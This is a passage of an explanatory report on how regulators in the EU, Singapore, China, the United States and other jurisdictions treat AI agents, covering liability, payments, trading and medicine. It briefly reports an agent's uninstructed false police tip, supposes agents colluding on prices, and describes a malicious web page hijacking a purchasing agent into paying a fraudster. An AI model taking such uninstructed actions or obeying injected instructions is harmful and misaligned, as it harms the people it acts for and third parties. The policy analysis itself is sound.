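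Four articles of the EU AI Act matter most for a high-risk agent. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, Article 12 requires automatic logs, Article 13 requires information that helps deployers interpret the system's output, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it runs. Deployers must also assign this oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log does not satisfy the duty of oversight. A hospital with perfect records would still fail that duty if nobody could interrupt the agent.

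The Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the technical design to companies, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A company could meet the logging duty with delegation credentials or another method, provided investigators can reconstruct who authorised an action.

The purchasing agent's work is not on the high-risk list, but a general-purpose product is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable, unless the provider consistently limits its use. A restriction in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes high-risk uses.

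Suppose a developer sells one agent for "any office task". Customers could foreseeably use it to screen job applicants, so the developer would have to either clearly exclude hiring or accept high-risk duties for the whole product, even for customers who use it only to buy supplies. Excluding hiring is cheaper, but it changes the product's description without necessarily changing what the agent can do.

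A deployer that ignores the exclusion can take on the provider's duties. If the hospital used its purchasing agent to sort emergency patients, it would become responsible for the agent's risk management and technical documentation, even though it cannot inspect the underlying model.

Under draft guidelines for the EU AI Act, splitting a decision between agents does not avoid the rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft treats several agents that feed one decision as a single system. The Commission expects to finalize the guidelines by the end of 2026, but even then they will not bind courts, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

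### What applies now, and who checks

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to the lack of finished technical standards, without which companies could not easily show that they complied.

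Even after those dates, a system already on the market generally does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. Developers often replace the model an agent runs on, so whether the agent has to comply will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

Some of the EU AI Act's rules already apply to agents. The Act bans certain harmful manipulation, and since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design new systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that this disclosure rule does not cover an agent that deals only with other machines. A hospital's agent therefore does not have to tell a supplier's sales agent that it is AI.

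*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that providers will assess the vast majority of listed high-risk uses themselves before release. Among these uses, only biometric systems require third-party assessment. High-risk systems in the product category, such as medical devices, also require it.

Two agents that use the same model and do the same job could have different supervisors, because supervision depends on who built the agent. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the agent and its general-purpose model, with exceptions for sectors such as finance. The AI Office would normally supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while a national authority would normally supervise an agent that HubSpot's customers build on an OpenAI model.

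### Guidance in Singapore, China and the United States

On January 22, 2026, Singapore's IMDA launched a governance framework written specifically for AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from someone else. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company that ignores the framework may find it harder to show a court that it took reasonable care.

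China's guidelines of May 2026 divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. According to the translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. Regulators would decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and could require filing, testing and recalls. Everyday uses such as office work would rely mainly on self-assessment and on rules set by online platforms.

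A hospital's purchasing agent could plausibly be classed either way, because ordering supplies is office work in a sensitive sector. The guidelines support mandatory standards for healthcare and transport but do not set them. Further law may follow. PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that China's State Council called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan.

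In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. It consists of voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. The initiative imposes no duties, but the law firm Pillsbury expects the resulting standards to influence procurement requirements and supervision, including in finance. If bank examiners start asking whether a bank follows a voluntary standard, the bank may find it hard not to adopt it.

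The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most restrictive of the general instruments, because it would confine agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Agents are already used beyond that limit in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies also advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity programmes.

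| Instrument | Scope | Main requirements or advice | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose models in the EU, with duties that depend on use | Risk management, logs, information and human oversight for high-risk systems | Yes | In force; high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework | Every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore | Limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls, user responsibility | No | Published in January 2026 |
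| China's guidelines | Agents in all sectors, with closer control of sensitive ones | Final say for users; filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | Policy direction, not a statute | Issued in May 2026; many measures still to be developed |
| NIST's initiative | Agents in all sectors | Voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research | No | Launched in February 2026 |
| Joint cybersecurity guidance | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Low-risk tasks only, least privilege, monitoring, use of existing security programmes | No | Published in May 2026 |

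American agencies issued more voluntary advice after the summer's incidents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents (which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents). The practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. They cover significant uninstructed actions that break "explicit or implicit" limits, so a company could not exclude an incident like the false police tip merely because its instructions did not mention forms. However, because the practices are voluntary, a company that told nobody about such an incident would not break any rule in the document.

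### Securities and banking

Brokers have supervised automated trading for many years, so many of their controls carry over to agents. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody could trace the result. It suggested that firms consider monitoring agents' access, recording their actions and deciding where a person should step in. FINRA regards its rules as technology-neutral, so a firm that must supervise its trading must also supervise trading by an agent.

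The 2010 Market Access Rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needs almost no adaptation for agents. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block those that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The check applies whether a trader, a script or an agent produced the order. The hospital's payment service works the same way when it refuses an order above $5,000.

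Checks required by law can still fail. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have risk controls on the orders they send to markets.

Laws that depend on a person's state of mind are harder to apply to agents. American law on market manipulation generally requires prosecutors or regulators to show intent or recklessness. If several firms' agents learned to move prices together, as pricing programs at German petrol stations appear to have done, investigators might find no one who intended it. They could still examine whether each firm had supervised its agent adequately. Inadequate supervision is easier to prove than intent, but proving it does not directly address the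 agents' joint effect on the market.

### Payments

Under payment law, liability for a transfer depends mainly on who authorised it. For bank transfers between American businesses, state commercial codes generally hold the customer to a payment order if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. If a malicious web page caused the purchasing agent to use valid credentials to pay a fraudster, the bank's procedure would have worked as designed. The hospital would probably bear the loss, so it has to rely on its own payment limits and list of approved accounts for protection.

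Consumers have stronger protection under a federal rule called Regulation E. A consumer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card normally loses at most $50 to unauthorised electronic transfers. However, a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

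That exception fits a relative who borrows a card and buys too much, but it is unclear how it applies to software. If an agent with its owner's login buys the wrong plane ticket, the bank can argue that the owner gave it access. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the owner can argue that the attacker made the payment and never had permission. The bank may see identical login details in both cases. A delegation credential recording the permitted purchase would help settle the dispute, but Regulation E does not require banks to accept one.

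### Medicine

Medical regulators look at what a product is for and whether a professional can check it. Under America's 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives doctors recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for those recommendations. An agent that changed a patient's dose by itself would not give the doctor that chance, so it would be unlikely to qualify.

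The same law distinguishes medical from administrative purposes and excludes software for administrative work such as managing inventory. The purchasing agent is therefore probably not regulated as a medical device, even though a purchasing error, such as ordering latex gloves, could injure an allergic surgeon.

In January 2026, Utah started a trial in which a system from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. By the rule of three (3/*n*), 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. Prescribing also has safeguards that do not depend on the AI, such as pharmacists, who can question or refuse a dangerous renewal.

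General-purpose agents are harder for medical regulators to handle because both American device law and the AI Act rely heavily on how a maker describes its product. American law tends to leave a product outside the device rules if its maker does not market it for medical use. The Commission's draft demands more of the maker, which must clearly rule out high-risk uses. Neither approach can prevent a patient from asking an ordinary office agent to manage their medicines.

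### Who answers for the harm

The deployer is usually the first party held responsible for an agent's mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a chatbot, so it sets little formal precedent, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that places orders.

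A California law, AB 316, has applied a similar principle since January 1, 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, or that someone else shares the blame. The law does not specify how a hospital, an agent developer and a model developer should divide the cost.

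A supplier may also face legal claims directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The applicant argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

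The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give European victims another option. For products sold from December 9, 2026, it treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. Suppose a defect causes the purchasing agent to substitute latex gloves, and a surgeon in Europe has a severe allergic reaction. She could claim against the agent developer and possibly against the model developer, as the maker of a defective component. She would still have to show that the defect caused her injury, though courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

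The directive does not cover a business's purely financial losses. If a faulty agent wasted $12,000 a night for five nights, the hospital's claim for $60,000 would depend largely on its contract with the developer. If the agent costs $500 a month and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, the hospital could recover at most $6,000.

The supplier can usually hold the hospital to such orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual cancel certain mistakes made while dealing with a company's program, if the program offered no chance to correct them. It gives a business no equivalent right when its own agent makes the mistake, so the hospital would have to rely on general contract law or the supplier's goodwill.

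Establishing what happened may be the hardest part. Liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles, and Steptoe's *AI Agents* argues that decentralised, adaptive systems strain that assumption. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that jointly approve a payment, each handling only part of the task. If the payment is wrong and the logs are scattered, it is difficult to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability in their internal policies, but a hospital's policy, for example, does not bind its suppliers. After a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

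### One regime, sector rules or existing law

Supporters of a single regime can point to the example of the hospital agent that spent an hour purchasing. The gaps in oversight were mostly between the steps, where no sector regulator has a reason to look. A general law could require a continuous log and a clear chain of authority for every step, from ordering drugs to paying for them. Developers also would not have to design a different log for each customer's industry.

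The main objection to a general law is that it cannot specify which actions are safe in each setting, such as which gloves an agent may substitute. EU legislators had to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties while experts worked on the standards, which gives this objection some weight. But the delay does not show that the rules will fail, and the Act already leaves much of the supervision of banks to financial authorities.

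Others would leave the rules to each sector's regulator and link the sectors through shared technical standards. A securities regulator can recognize a dangerous trading order and already has inspectors, records and penalties. If every sector used the same format for identifiers and logs, an investigator could trace an agent's actions from a pharmacy order to a bank payment. China's guidelines partly follow this approach by giving sector regulators a role alongside the internet authority.

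Shared standards work only if organisations adopt them, and a sector regulator cannot require anything of a company outside its authority. A drug regulator can inspect a hospital's morphine orders but may have no power over the software firm that built the hospital's agent. Small regulators may also lack staff who understand agents. Common standards would make the evidence easier to combine, but someone would still need the authority to demand it.

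A third group considers existing law sufficient. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, because its existing ones require firms to treat customers properly and hold managers responsible. This approach avoids definitions that soon become outdated, and it applies immediately. The Market Access Rule, for example, has covered agents since they began trading shares and needed no amendment.

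Many existing laws, though, can be enforced only after someone has discovered the harm and can prove who caused it. The Philadelphia police could not have complained about the false tip during the 81 days before Anthropic told them. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised Britain's financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach that it said exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. Insurers and courts may eventually push companies towards better controls, but they need incidents to learn from, and agents can spread faster than courts decide cases.

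The case for new general rules is therefore strongest for the few things that every sector needs and none can supply alone, namely reliable identification, records that connect an agent's actions across organisations, and prompt notice to victims. Sector regulators are better placed to decide what an agent may prescribe, trade or pay for. Regulators would still disagree over agents like the hospital's, because one would treat its choice of gloves as a purchasing decision and another as a safety risk.
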